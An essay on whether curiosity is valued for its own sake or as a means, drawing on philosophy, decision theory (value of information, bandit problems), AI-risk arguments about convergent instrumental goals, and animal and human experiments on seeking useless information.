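# Curiosity as an end and as a means, in people and in AI

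## What does it mean to want knowledge for its own sake?

Curiosity is the desire to find things out. In people it ranges from a glance towards a strange noise to a lifetime of basic science, and much of it has no practical benefit. Psychologists and neuroscientists study why humans and other animals look for information, and philosophers ask what kind of value knowledge has. Engineers have built artificial versions of curiosity into machines that learn by trial and error. All this work bears on whether a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would want to understand the world even when that understanding was not useful, as people often do, or would investigate only as far as knowledge served its other goals.

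This section uses some terms from decision theory and machine learning. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a driver in traffic. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about, such as getting home by six. An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal, such as a navigation app that compares routes and picks the fastest. A reward is a signal that marks an action as good, such as a biscuit for a dog that sits or, in machine learning, a number. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by reward. The system may not learn what the trainer intended, as when a dog learns to sit only when it can smell a biscuit.

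Any agent that learns by trying things has to divide its time between exploration and exploitation. Somebody new to a town can try an unfamiliar restaurant, which may be bad but will teach them something, or go back to the best one so far. *Active learning and decision making*, an editorial on how brains seek information, describes exploration as temporarily giving up a valuable action to learn about less certain and possibly better ones. The newcomer explores to find better dinners, which doesn't require any love of novelty.

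### Ends and means

A traveller who looks up the time of a train wants that fact to help her make a trip, and if the trip falls through she stops wanting it. The fact had instrumental value for her, which means it was valuable because it helped her get something else. A thing has terminal value, which philosophers also call final value, for an agent who wants it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking repeatedly why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "It just is", and the thing being asked about is then good for its own sake. A thing can have both kinds of value, as knowledge of anatomy does for a doctor who loves the subject and uses it every day.

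The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1996) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that many writers confuse two contrasts when they treat "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". The contrast between final and instrumental value concerns how someone values a thing, as an end or as a means. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns where the thing's goodness comes from, the thing itself or some other source. Someone can therefore value a thing as an end even if it isn't good in itself. In an example from Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, a child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear has no value at all. Kant held that everyone wants happiness as an end, but that it is good only when a good will accompanies it.

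The question about AI concerns how an agent values knowledge. Even a proof that knowledge is good in itself would not settle whether a given machine wanted it. This distinction is easy to miss because psychologists who write of "intrinsic motivation" usually mean wanting something for its own sake, which in Korsgaard's terms is final value.

Langton also found a gap in the scheme. A man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage values it neither purely for itself nor for its effects. People can value knowledge in the same way. A woman might learn her grandmother's dialect out of attachment to her grandmother, even though everyone she could have spoken it with has died.

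### Three things called curiosity

People use the word "curiosity" for at least three things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, distinguish them in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is investigative behaviour, such as prodding, tasting, looking things up or running experiments. The second is a drive that makes it unpleasant to leave a question open and rewarding to find the answer. The third is a considered judgement that knowing is good, which a person can defend in an argument.

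Something can investigate without either a drive to know or a judgement that knowledge is worth having. A robot vacuum cleaner explores a new flat and maps it because the map helps it clean faster. Living things are less clear cases. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* will leave a rich patch of food to explore, which Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* explains by the chance that something learned now will be useful later. It is hard to say whether the worm has anything resembling pleasure, but it surely makes no judgement about the worth of knowledge.

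Yudkowsky and Soares describe a far more sophisticated investigator of the same type. It notices from past discoveries that odd things sometimes turn out to matter for reasons nobody foresaw, so it adopts a policy for deciding what to investigate. It always looks into a strange squawking in the bathroom, digs up a discoloured patch of ground only when digging takes little effort, and never checks in the morning that its hand is still attached to its wrist. It refines the policy with experience. This agent would do much of what a curious person does, but it need not enjoy any of it.

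The drive and the judgement can also occur separately. *Curiosity or savouring*, a psychological study of information-seeking, gives purposeless scrolling through an Instagram feed as an example of useless curiosity, and many people who do this would later say they had wasted the evening. A student may sincerely believe it is worth knowing how lightning works and still be bored by the equations. Hardly anyone doubts that a capable AI would investigate, but people disagree about whether it would have anything like the drive, and whether it would, on reflection, judge knowledge worth having.

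### The uselessness test

Investigators with very different motives can behave alike, so we need a way to tell wanting knowledge from wanting what it brings. The natural test is to remove every use of a piece of knowledge and see whether the agent will still give up money, effort, time or some other reward to get it. A traveller who wanted a timetable only for a trip will spend no effort on getting it once the trip is cancelled. G. E. Moore proposed a similar test in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sought to find out what is intrinsically good by asking which things we would judge good if they existed entirely alone. Unlike Moore's method, the uselessness test doesn't require a judgement about goodness. It measures only what an agent gives up, so it also works on animals and machines that have no views on ethics.

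The test cannot separate the drive from the judgement, because either can lead an agent to give something up for knowledge. Telling them apart would take a further question, such as whether the agent would keep its curiosity if it could switch it off.

Aristotle thought that people plainly want knowledge for its own sake. He wrote in *Metaphysics* that "all men by nature desire to know," and his first evidence was the delight people take in their senses, above all in sight, even when they have no action in view. He also argued from history that people took up the theoretical sciences only once they had secured the necessities of life and most of its comforts, and that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure. These people wondered at the moon and the stars and wanted to escape their own ignorance, so he concluded that they were not seeking some further advantage.

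The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because leisure removes the pressure of need but not other rewards. Aristotle himself mentions admiration. He says that people admired inventors as wise, and most admired those whose arts were not meant to be useful. An Egyptian priest with leisure could therefore have studied geometry in order to be admired.

David Hume argued in *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that people enjoy mathematics chiefly for the exercise of the mind, and don't want its truths merely as truths. Someone who compares two bodies with a pair of compasses can be as correct and as certain that they are equal as someone who has followed a proof, but the pleasure comes with the proof. Sums in arithmetic also have true and certain answers, but doing them is tedious. People who love to trace a demonstration would get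 little from a trustworthy friend who just told them the result.

Hume doubted that mental exercise alone could explain the pleasure of pursuing truth. Anyone can make up algebra problems forever, but few mathematicians care to. The truth must also seem important. This puzzled Hume, because some philosophers had ruined their health and fortunes seeking truths they thought useful to the world, yet otherwise showed no concern for the world. They would have lost all interest in the work if convinced that their discoveries had no consequences, even though they cared nothing for those consequences. His solution was that importance acts on the imagination and holds our attention, without which mental exercise gives no pleasure. He compared philosophy to hunting. A rich man with no need of the meat will happily spend hours hunting partridges but gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because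 only partridges are fit for the table.

Aristotle and Hume would expect different results from the uselessness test. On Aristotle's view, people should go on paying for knowledge that has no use. Hume's philosophers would stop, even though the useful results never moved them. Korsgaard noticed that people value some luxurious tools, such as a beautifully enamelled frying pan, in a similar way, for their own sakes but "under the condition of their usefulness". A person may love knowledge in that way, so an agent that stops paying when the knowledge is no longer useful may still have wanted it for its own sake.

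### Why the test is hard to run cleanly

An agent that keeps paying for information it can't use is also hard to interpret. Suppose a student has sat an exam and the results come out on Friday. Nothing can change her grade now, but she pays a small fee to learn it today. In laboratory experiments, people have given up money, exerted themselves and even endured pain to learn the outcome of a lottery early, according to *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, a study of people's interest in outcomes they passed up. The student may simply want to know, but *To know or not to know* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments in humans and other animals, lists several other explanations.

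She may expect a good grade and want more time to enjoy it. If so, she is paying for pleasant news, and would probably pay less, or nothing, if she feared she had failed. Or she may want to prepare, by booking a table for a celebration or getting ready for a difficult conversation with her parents. A caged animal can do something similar by salivating or moving towards the feeder before the food arrives. Preparation doesn't change the outcome but makes it worth a little more, so knowing early is still useful.

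Relief from doubt is a harder case. Hume thought that curiosity about the neighbours' affairs, unlike the love of science, came from doubt, which is unpleasant because it keeps the mind shifting from one idea to another. If relief from doubt counts as a use, almost nobody could want knowledge for its own sake, and by the same rule nobody would want music for its own sake. It seems better to count as a use only what the knowledge brings beyond the satisfaction of having it. The student's joy at a high grade would then count as a use, but her relief at no longer wondering would not, because that relief is part of the satisfaction of knowing.

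The behaviour may also be a misfire. According to a study of starlings described by Ajuwon and colleagues, the birds choose useless advance signals because, in the wild, they can almost always use advance signals about food. The experimenter has removed the use but left in place the mechanism that evolved to exploit it. This does not by itself show that the birds have no desire for information as such, because how a desire began does not settle what it now aims at. Langton's miser values money for its own sake, though he could hardly have come to do so if money had never bought anything. *Metacognition of curiosity*, a study of how well people predict their own curiosity, allows that a desire for useless information may likewise arise, in a species or in a single life, because information is so often useful.

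The hardest difficulty to remove is that a fact with no use today may have one next year, and no experimenter can rule that out. *Comparative curiosity*, a study of great apes and children, discusses a strict definition under which an animal is curious only if it sacrifices rewards for information, gains no strategic benefit from the information, and gives up more when there is more to learn. An ape that tries an unfamiliar fruit does not qualify, because what it learns about the fruit could be useful later. *Comparative curiosity* argues that this definition is too strict because it fits only very special situations.

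Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an investigator that would use resources to learn many facts that look useless to an observer, because such facts sometimes turn out to matter. It would want none of them for their own sake. A clean test of an AI would therefore have to remove every use that the AI itself expects, including the vague ones.

### The claim about AI

The disputed claim is that a highly capable AI would investigate a great deal because knowledge helps with almost any goal, but would not value knowledge for its own sake.

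Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not value curiosity for its own sake, mainly because an agent can work out what information is worth without feeling curious. They call this outcome the most likely one, but not guaranteed. They allow that language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text, may come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They are more confident that AIs will not care about the specifically human kind of curiosity.

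The answer matters to people who worry about AI because some of those who want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, expect it to have human-like feelings and values. They expect it to delight in novelty, be moved by beauty, feel for others and deal fairly, because in people these traits go along with intelligence and are useful. Curiosity is about the most favourable case for this view, since every capable mind needs to find things out. If the need to investigate brings a love of knowledge with it, then perhaps the need to cooperate brings a love of fairness. But if a mind can investigate just as well without caring about knowledge for its own sake, the usefulness of fairness or empathy is no reason to expect an AI to care about those either, and its developers would have to find a way to instil such values deliberately.

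## How much would an agent investigate if it cared only about results?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on the idea that an agent can work out what an answer is worth without feeling curious about it. Decision theorists measure this worth exactly, as the value of information, which is the payoff an agent expects if it chooses after learning the answer, minus the payoff it expects if it chooses now. Ronald Howard first defined it in 1966, according to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a paper on predicting what AI systems have reason to observe or influence.

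Suppose a baker can sell her cakes to a shop for a sure profit of 5, or take them to an outdoor fair, where she makes 10 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. The chance of a dry day is 0.4. If she has to choose now, the fair would make her 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so she goes to the shop and makes 5. If she could learn the weather first, she would go to the fair on dry days and the shop on wet ones, and make 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average. A perfect forecast is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 2.

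A fact that would not change her choice is worth nothing to her. If the shop paid 11, she would sell there in any weather and have no use for a forecast. A forecast can also be worthless even if it tells her something about the weather. A forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time, on dry and wet days alike, is worth 1 to her, but one who is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 0. A forecast of dry weather from the second forecaster raises the chance of a dry day only to one half, and at those odds she would earn no more on average at the fair than at the shop.

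### When free information helps and when it hurts

The British mathematician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that free information never lowers the payoff a rational agent expects. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct for the evidence behind it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that lay in an archive until 1986.

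The proof is short. Whatever the baker learns, she can still do what she would have done without learning it. She will do something else only if the answer makes the alternative look better. For each possible answer, then, she expects to do at least as well as if she had ignored it, and so she also expects to do at least as well on average. In symbols, where *e* stands for a possible answer and *a* for an action:

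Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ E[payoff of *a*, given *e*] ≥ maxₐ E[payoff of *a*]

The left side is what she expects to gain if she looks first, and the right side is what she expects to gain if she doesn't. The two are equal only when one action would be best whatever the answer, as with the 60 per cent forecaster.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* examines in detail. The observation must take no money or time and must not make the agent miss other opportunities. It must also not change anything that affects whether the agent's action succeeds. Opening a smuggler's suitcase breaks this condition, because it gives the smuggler a reason to harm the person who opened it. The agent must maximise expected payoff, revise its probabilities by the standard rule and know that it will do both after looking. Finally, the possible answers must exclude one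 another, so that the agent learns exactly which of them is true.

Ahmed and Salow show what can go wrong without that last condition. In their example, an unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Anyone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. Now suppose a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Before looking, a person gives each bet a 50% chance of winning and sensibly declines both. After looking, she thinks "even" has a two in three chance, buys that bet and loses. If the hand is at an even number, the glance leads her to bet on "odd", and she loses again. She can't correct for this by betting the other way, because she would need to know exactly which three positions her glance had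 left open, and her eyesight isn't good enough for that. The example depends on how perception works, because she would bet correctly if the glance left her confident enough in the middle position.

Their other case involves a common pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described. Most people prefer a million dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Suppose a lottery number from 1 to 100 decides the outcome in both choices, with numbers 2 to 11 winning the five million. A person with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, both choices become one between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of five million. She can't keep both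 of her original preferences, so in at least one of the two situations she expects that the news would make her abandon the option she now prefers, and she would do better not to hear it. Such preferences violate standard decision theory, but some decision theorists defend them as a reasonable dislike of uneven outcomes.

In this report, an optimizer has no Allais preferences, though it could have imprecise sensors. Neither gives an agent much reason to avoid information in general. It will far more often leave a question alone because the answer isn't worth the time and resources needed to find it.

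Ahmed and Salow also propose a principle that survives both counterexamples. An agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, but it need not learn the answer. A gambler could program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, and never find out which metal it was. The baker could leave her cakes with a driver who takes them to the fair if it is dry and to the shop if it rains. An agent that cares only about results loses nothing this way, but an agent that wants to know the answer still doesn't have it.

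### Which facts could matter

Everitt and colleagues show how to find which facts could be valuable to an agent before anyone has put numbers on them. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which one point represents the agent's decision and others represent its payoffs. To test a variable that is not an effect of the decision, they add an arrow from it to the decision, as if the agent could observe it. The variable can have value only if it still carries information about the payoffs that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

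Everitt and colleagues proved that no test using only the diagram can do better than this one. A variable that fails is not worth knowing under any choice of probabilities and payoffs, and at least one choice makes a variable that passes worth knowing. In their example, a university trains a system to predict applicants' grades. A student's race affects which high school she attends, which affects her education and therefore her grades. Her gender affects none of these. The school is therefore worth observing, but gender is not. Race adds nothing once the system knows the school, although it would be worth knowing if the school were hidden.

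The test covers a single decision, and it does not measure how useful a fact is. An agent with a narrow task, such as the grade predictor, can ignore most of the world. But if an agent's goal reached far into the future, few facts would be completely unrelated to the result, so how much it investigated would depend almost entirely on how useful each fact was and the time and resources needed to learn it.

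### Choosing again and again

An answer can also be useful many times. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the textbook case of a row of levers that deliver rewards, with too little time to pull them all. Suppose there are only two levers. A familiar one gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull. An untried one has a 0.2 probability of giving 1 at every pull, and otherwise never gives anything, so a single pull is enough to find out which kind it is.

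The first pull of the untried lever yields 0.2 on average, 0.3 less than the known lever. But it also gives the agent a one-in-five chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every later pull, which is worth 0.1 per pull on average. Three later pulls would only make up the initial loss, so the agent needs at least five pulls left, counting the trial, to gain on average.

| Pulls left | Expected total from the familiar lever | Expected total from trying the new one first |
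|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

The agent explores at most once, because after one exploratory pull it knows everything about both levers. It then stays with the better lever until the end, however many pulls remain. The agent is more willing to explore when it has more pulls left, but it still needs only one pull to do so.

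The calculation is much harder when there are several uncertain levers and their payoffs vary from pull to pull. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins solved one important class of these problems. His solution gives each lever a number, now called its Gittins index, and the best policy is always to pull the lever with the highest index. Suppose the agent can either take a fixed payment every turn or start pulling the lever, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. The index is the payment that makes these two options equally good. If every pull has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the untried lever has an index of about 0.71, although its expected payoff is only 0.2, because the agent can keep pulling the lever if it pays well and switch if it doesn't. If the chance of ending is 50 per cent, the index falls to 0.33 and the agent should leave the lever alone.

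### Why most goals make learning useful

These calculations are the same whether the payoff is money, wins at chess or lives saved. In each case the agent would do better by learning which lever was good. Philosophers call an aim like this a convergent instrumental goal, because agents with very different final goals all have reason to adopt it.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that almost any goal would give a rational system four "drives", including one towards efficiency and one towards creativity. He defined a drive as a tendency the system follows unless it has an explicit reason not to. The creativity drive is a tendency to look for new ways to achieve the goal, and Omohundro thought it could even give rise to music and poetry. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that such a system should be expected to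 invest in learning itself, because learning faster would improve its performance for the rest of its existence. It would also study its own workings closely before changing them, since a mistake could alter its goals.

The argument is about what a rational agent would gain, so it applies to an AI only as far as the AI behaves rationally. Omohundro thought self-improving systems would come to behave rationally, because they would find and remove any flaws that wasted their resources.

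The same reasoning limits how much such an agent would learn. Omohundro compared a system dividing its resources with a designer deciding how much space in a body to give the heart and the lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the designer should shift space to the heart until the two changes would help equally. An agent that followed this rule would stop putting resources into research when they would do more good elsewhere. Omohundro also applied the rule to memory, which in his account exists only to improve later decisions. A system that had met a tiger would keep what it learned in full, compress less important experiences and forget the useless ones. Few people who love history would choose which parts of it to remember by how much they helped with later decisions.

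How much an agent would investigate depends on its situation as much as its goal. An agent that can consult a reliable expert may have little use for knowledge of its own. An agent may also need to investigate less once its situation changes. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock to settle on, attaches itself there for life and then digests part of its brain.

### Paperclips and cheesecake

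If learning is useful only up to a point, an agent with enough time might reach that point. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It spends some of its resources searching for better ways to harvest materials and make paperclips, and the rest using the best methods it has found. At first it searches a lot. As improvements become smaller and harder to find, it searches less and produces more, until it is repeating the most efficient method it knows. Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that every rational agent must sometimes get bored with exploiting what it knows and go exploring. He granted that every such agent faces a trade-off between the two, but thought that human boredom was just one way of handling it, and that people now seek novelty for its own sake.

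The search can end even when the goal is harder to specify than making paperclips. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can rule out a sugar cube in advance, but it has to try anything that might be the best cheesecake. If it had a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them over its first million years without ever repeating a recipe. Once the expected gain from trying another recipe is negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. It knows that a human would be bored, but it doesn't care. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real AI to want only cheesecake. For the example, they assume that each recipe tastes the same to the AI once it has learned the taste, and that the AI has no built-in dislike of repetition.

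Suppose each new cheesecake recipe has a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent with 1,000 cheesecakes to eat does best if it keeps trying new recipes until it finds one that scores about 0.97 or higher, which takes 33 tries on average. An agent with a million to eat should hold out for about 0.999, which takes roughly 1,000 tries. The second agent explores more, but exploring takes up only about 0.1 per cent of its meals, compared with about 3 per cent for the first.

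### Would the search ever run out?

Critics of the paperclip case reply that the AI stops searching only because it has exhausted the useful possibilities. An efficient agent that had barely explored the possibilities would avoid repeating what it had already tried, which would look like boredom from the outside. On this view, boredom is a convergent instrumental goal. Exploration could also take a very long time. An AI that wanted to spread through a galaxy would have to run experiments on that scale, and some would take thousands of years to give a result.

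The answer depends a lot on how good the undiscovered options might be. The cheesecake scores above had a ceiling, so an agent that had reached 0.999 had almost nothing left to gain. If there were no ceiling, and a recipe twice as good were four times as rare, the best policy would be to try new recipes for about 40 per cent of all meals on average, whether the agent had a thousand meals ahead of it or a million. Yudkowsky's picture of a brief search followed by endless repetition assumes that improvements run out quickly, while his critics assume that they don't. His assumption is plausible for paperclips, because every paperclip requires some minimum amount of matter and energy. It is less obvious for goals whose best outcomes nobody can describe yet.

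A related objection starts from random search. In mathematical models, a good way to find scarce targets in unknown locations is a Lévy flight, which consists of many short moves and an occasional very long one. Fruit flies seem to search in roughly this way. If restlessness is close to the best way to search, we might expect a more intelligent agent to have a better version of it rather than do without it.

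This is a good reason to expect varied behaviour during a search. But an agent that uses a Lévy flight to find something has no reason to continue once another find would not be worth the effort. In chess, for example, computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so a player who cared only about winning would have nothing left to investigate in those endings. The universe contains far more to investigate than a chess ending does. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can settle every mathematical question, so an agent could never be sure it had found every useful theorem. But even if the questions never ran out, the next one might not be worth the effort of answering.

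A changing world gives an agent a better reason to keep investigating. If the levers' payoffs drifted over time, it would have to retry abandoned levers now and then. Intelligent rivals would also give it a reason to continue, since they could invent something that made its best method obsolete. The cheesecake AI stops partly because Yudkowsky and Soares gave it a stable world and no competitors. In a changing or competitive world, an agent that cared only about results might investigate for as long as it existed. It would still choose its questions for their expected use, and would not spend resources on knowledge it was sure had none.

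### Knowledge with unforeseen uses

An agent can rarely be sure of that, which leads to a different objection. Suppose somebody notices an odd patch of dirt and has no particular reason to think it important. She digs because she is curious, and finds buried treasure. A machine that dug only when it expected a benefit would not have dug there.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their investigator, with its policy for odd things, could estimate how often such digs turn up something useful. Suppose that one in 200 has, and that those finds were worth 1,000 on average. Another dig is worth 5 on average, even if the agent has no idea what it might find. It should dig if digging costs 2 and walk on if digging costs 10. The textbook formula adds up the benefits of particular answers, but an agent with the general concept can also estimate the chance that some answer or other will be useful.

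They add that human curiosity is unlikely to be the best possible guide. For a very long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning. An agent that tracked which inquiries had led to useful results could adjust its interests much faster than evolution adjusted ours.

The reply shows that an agent without curiosity need not ignore the odd patch of dirt, but it is less convincing about how well the agent would do. An agent that has never dug anywhere has no record to consult, so it has to start from a guess, as with the untried lever. Records can also mislead, because people tell stories about the hole with treasure in it and forget the empty ones. The hardest cases are those where almost all the value comes from very rare discoveries. If one idle inquiry in a million transforms medicine, an agent could look back over 100,000 of them, find no such discovery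 and conclude that idle inquiry was a waste of time. A careful agent would allow for this, but its estimate would depend heavily on what it had assumed at the start.

### The cost of an exact calculation

Even with perfect estimates, an agent could seldom calculate the value of information exactly. To value the answer to a question, it has to find the best action for each possible answer, and twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers. The agent can't value each question separately and add up the values, because two facts that are useless alone may be valuable together, like the two halves of a treasure map.

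Sequences of choices are harder to evaluate. With ten levers that each either pay or don't, 20 pulls can unfold in about 10²⁶ ways. The Gittins index avoids most of the computation by letting the agent assess each lever separately, but this works only if the levers are independent and each stays unchanged while the agent pulls the others. If success with one lever suggests that its neighbour is good too, pulling the lever with the highest index may no longer be the best choice. Such dependence is very common in science, where an experiment on one question often bears on others.

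Calculation also uses time and energy, so an agent has to decide how long to spend choosing what to investigate. It could try to calculate that too, but doing so would take more time and energy, and at some point the agent has to act on a rule it has not checked. Any real agent, however capable, would therefore use approximations for at least some of its choices about what to learn. One approximation that needs little calculation is a standing drive to look into whatever is new or surprising.

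## Do people want knowledge they cannot use?

People with a lasting desire for knowledge as an end should sometimes give up something for information they can't use. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, first with pigeons and rats. In most of the experiments, chance determines the reward, the subject can't change it, and the experimenter offers to reveal the result a little early.

### Monkeys

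In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two macaques chose between two coloured targets on a screen. Either choice brought a drink of water a few seconds later, equally likely to be big or small. One colour brought up a symbol that showed which size was coming, and the other brought up a symbol with no meaning. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always.

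The monkeys might have wanted the information so they could prepare, for instance by tensing their cheeks to enjoy the water more. The experimenters tested this with a second task in which every trial showed an informative symbol well before the water arrived. The monkeys chose only whether to see the symbol immediately or after a delay, and they chose to see it immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative colour.

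Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 brain cells that probably release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. The cells that became more active when a big drink was coming also became more active when information was coming, and this effect was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. So the brain seems to treat early information somewhat like water. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka left open several explanations for this similarity.

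In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (2015), Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues measured how much water monkeys would give up to learn early whether a gamble had won. The monkeys chose between two gambles, only one of which revealed its result straight away. They took that gamble even when its prize was up to 25 per cent smaller, according to the University of Rochester, and were more eager for early news when the stakes were higher.

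### Paying a few cents to know sooner

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) adapted the task for people in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Forty students and staff at the University of Melbourne played a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal chances. During an 18-second wait, five cards turned over one by one. Players could choose a set in which mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss, or a set whose colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted from the prize if the player won.

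When the meaningful cards were free, the players chose them clearly more than half the time, and at every price some players bought them. Someone who cared only about money would have no preference when these cards were free and would never pay for them. Over the experiment, the players gave up 2.9 per cent of what they could have won. Their preference did not fade over about an hour of play, so they were not just learning how the cards worked. A second group of 40 gave up about as much, and chose the meaningful cards slightly more often when the cards turned over faster.

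In a much larger experiment, people were willing to pay more. For *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 565 people chose between pairs of gambles for small sums. Some gambles came with a signal that revealed the result early. On average, people would give up one cent for the signal, or 17 per cent of the average gamble's expected payout. In a similar task with juice, one of four monkeys gave up 16 per cent.

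People were willing to pay 1.06 cents for the signal when the result was uncertain, and 0.72 cents when the result was already certain and the signal gave no new information. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that people in the second case may have liked an extra visual cue, or wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. Only the remaining 0.34 cents, about 6 per cent of the expected payout, depended on the result being uncertain. The amount people would pay rose with uncertainty in 60 per cent of individuals, but the rise was statistically clear in only 12 per cent of them, whereas it was clear in all four monkeys.

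Several variations of the basic experiment have also found that people seek information they cannot use. They did so even under acute stress, according to *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could learn the result of a coin flip early if they accepted pain, and they accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials.

### Trivia, magic tricks and electric pens

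Lottery news is about a reward, so wanting it is a poor model of wondering why the sky is blue. Kang and colleagues (2009) instead scanned the brains of 19 people as they read 40 trivia questions and rated how curious they were about each answer. High curiosity was associated with activity in the left caudate. Nautilus' *Why Curiosity Can Be Both Painful and Pleasurable* explains that this region also becomes active when people expect something pleasant. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reports that people in Kang's research would also wait for answers, and waited longer when they were more curious.

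In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity or hunger. In the first experiment, 32 people who had not eaten for at least two hours watched 45 short films of magic tricks and looked at 45 pictures of food. After each one, they rated their curiosity about the secret or their appetite for the food. A wheel then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six, and they decided whether to take it. Winning improved their chance of learning the secret or getting the food after the experiment, while losing made a shock more likely.

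People gambled more often when they were more curious, even after Lau and colleagues accounted for the odds. Appetite had about the same effect. Curiosity did not seem to make people misjudge the odds, since 29 others who estimated their chances before deciding gave similar estimates whether or not they were curious. Another 61 people made such choices in a brain scanner, about either magic tricks or trivia. Curiosity swayed them too, though less than appetite did.

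The experimenters set the shock at a level that each person found uncomfortable but not painful. In the end they gave nobody a shock, but most participants expected one. In the later experiments, 89 per cent rated their expectation at 3 or more out of 5.

In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left 54 students alone, one at a time, with pens that supposedly came from an earlier experiment. Some of the pens gave real shocks when clicked. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half the students knew which pens these were, while the other half knew only that some would give a shock. The first group clicked about three pens on average and the second about five, according to ZME Science. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* describes another comparison, in which people clicked 42 per cent of the pens whose outcome was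 uncertain and 14 per cent of the others. People who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it also reported feeling worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*.

A student alone in a room with a pile of pens may also be bored, and unpredictable pens are more entertaining than predictable ones. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* found no clear preference for shocks of unpredictable strength among people who shocked themselves during time set aside for pleasant thoughts. But their behavior looks more like curiosity than a taste for shocks, because most of them tried all four kinds on offer, and fewer people did so in a second study in which they had already felt each strength.

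### The information gap

In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap feels like a deprivation, as hunger does, and they look for the missing information to make the feeling stop. This curiosity doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. A person who can name six of the seven dwarfs may badly want the seventh name, yet feel no curiosity about a pension scheme that will affect her for decades.

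The theory predicts that someone who knows nothing about a subject will feel little curiosity about it, because she can't see what is missing. It also predicts that her curiosity will grow as she gets closer to the full answer, and that people will want a fact more if it completes a picture. Loewenstein described an experiment in which people could click on blank squares to uncover what lay behind them. They uncovered more squares when the squares together hid one large animal than when each hid a different animal.

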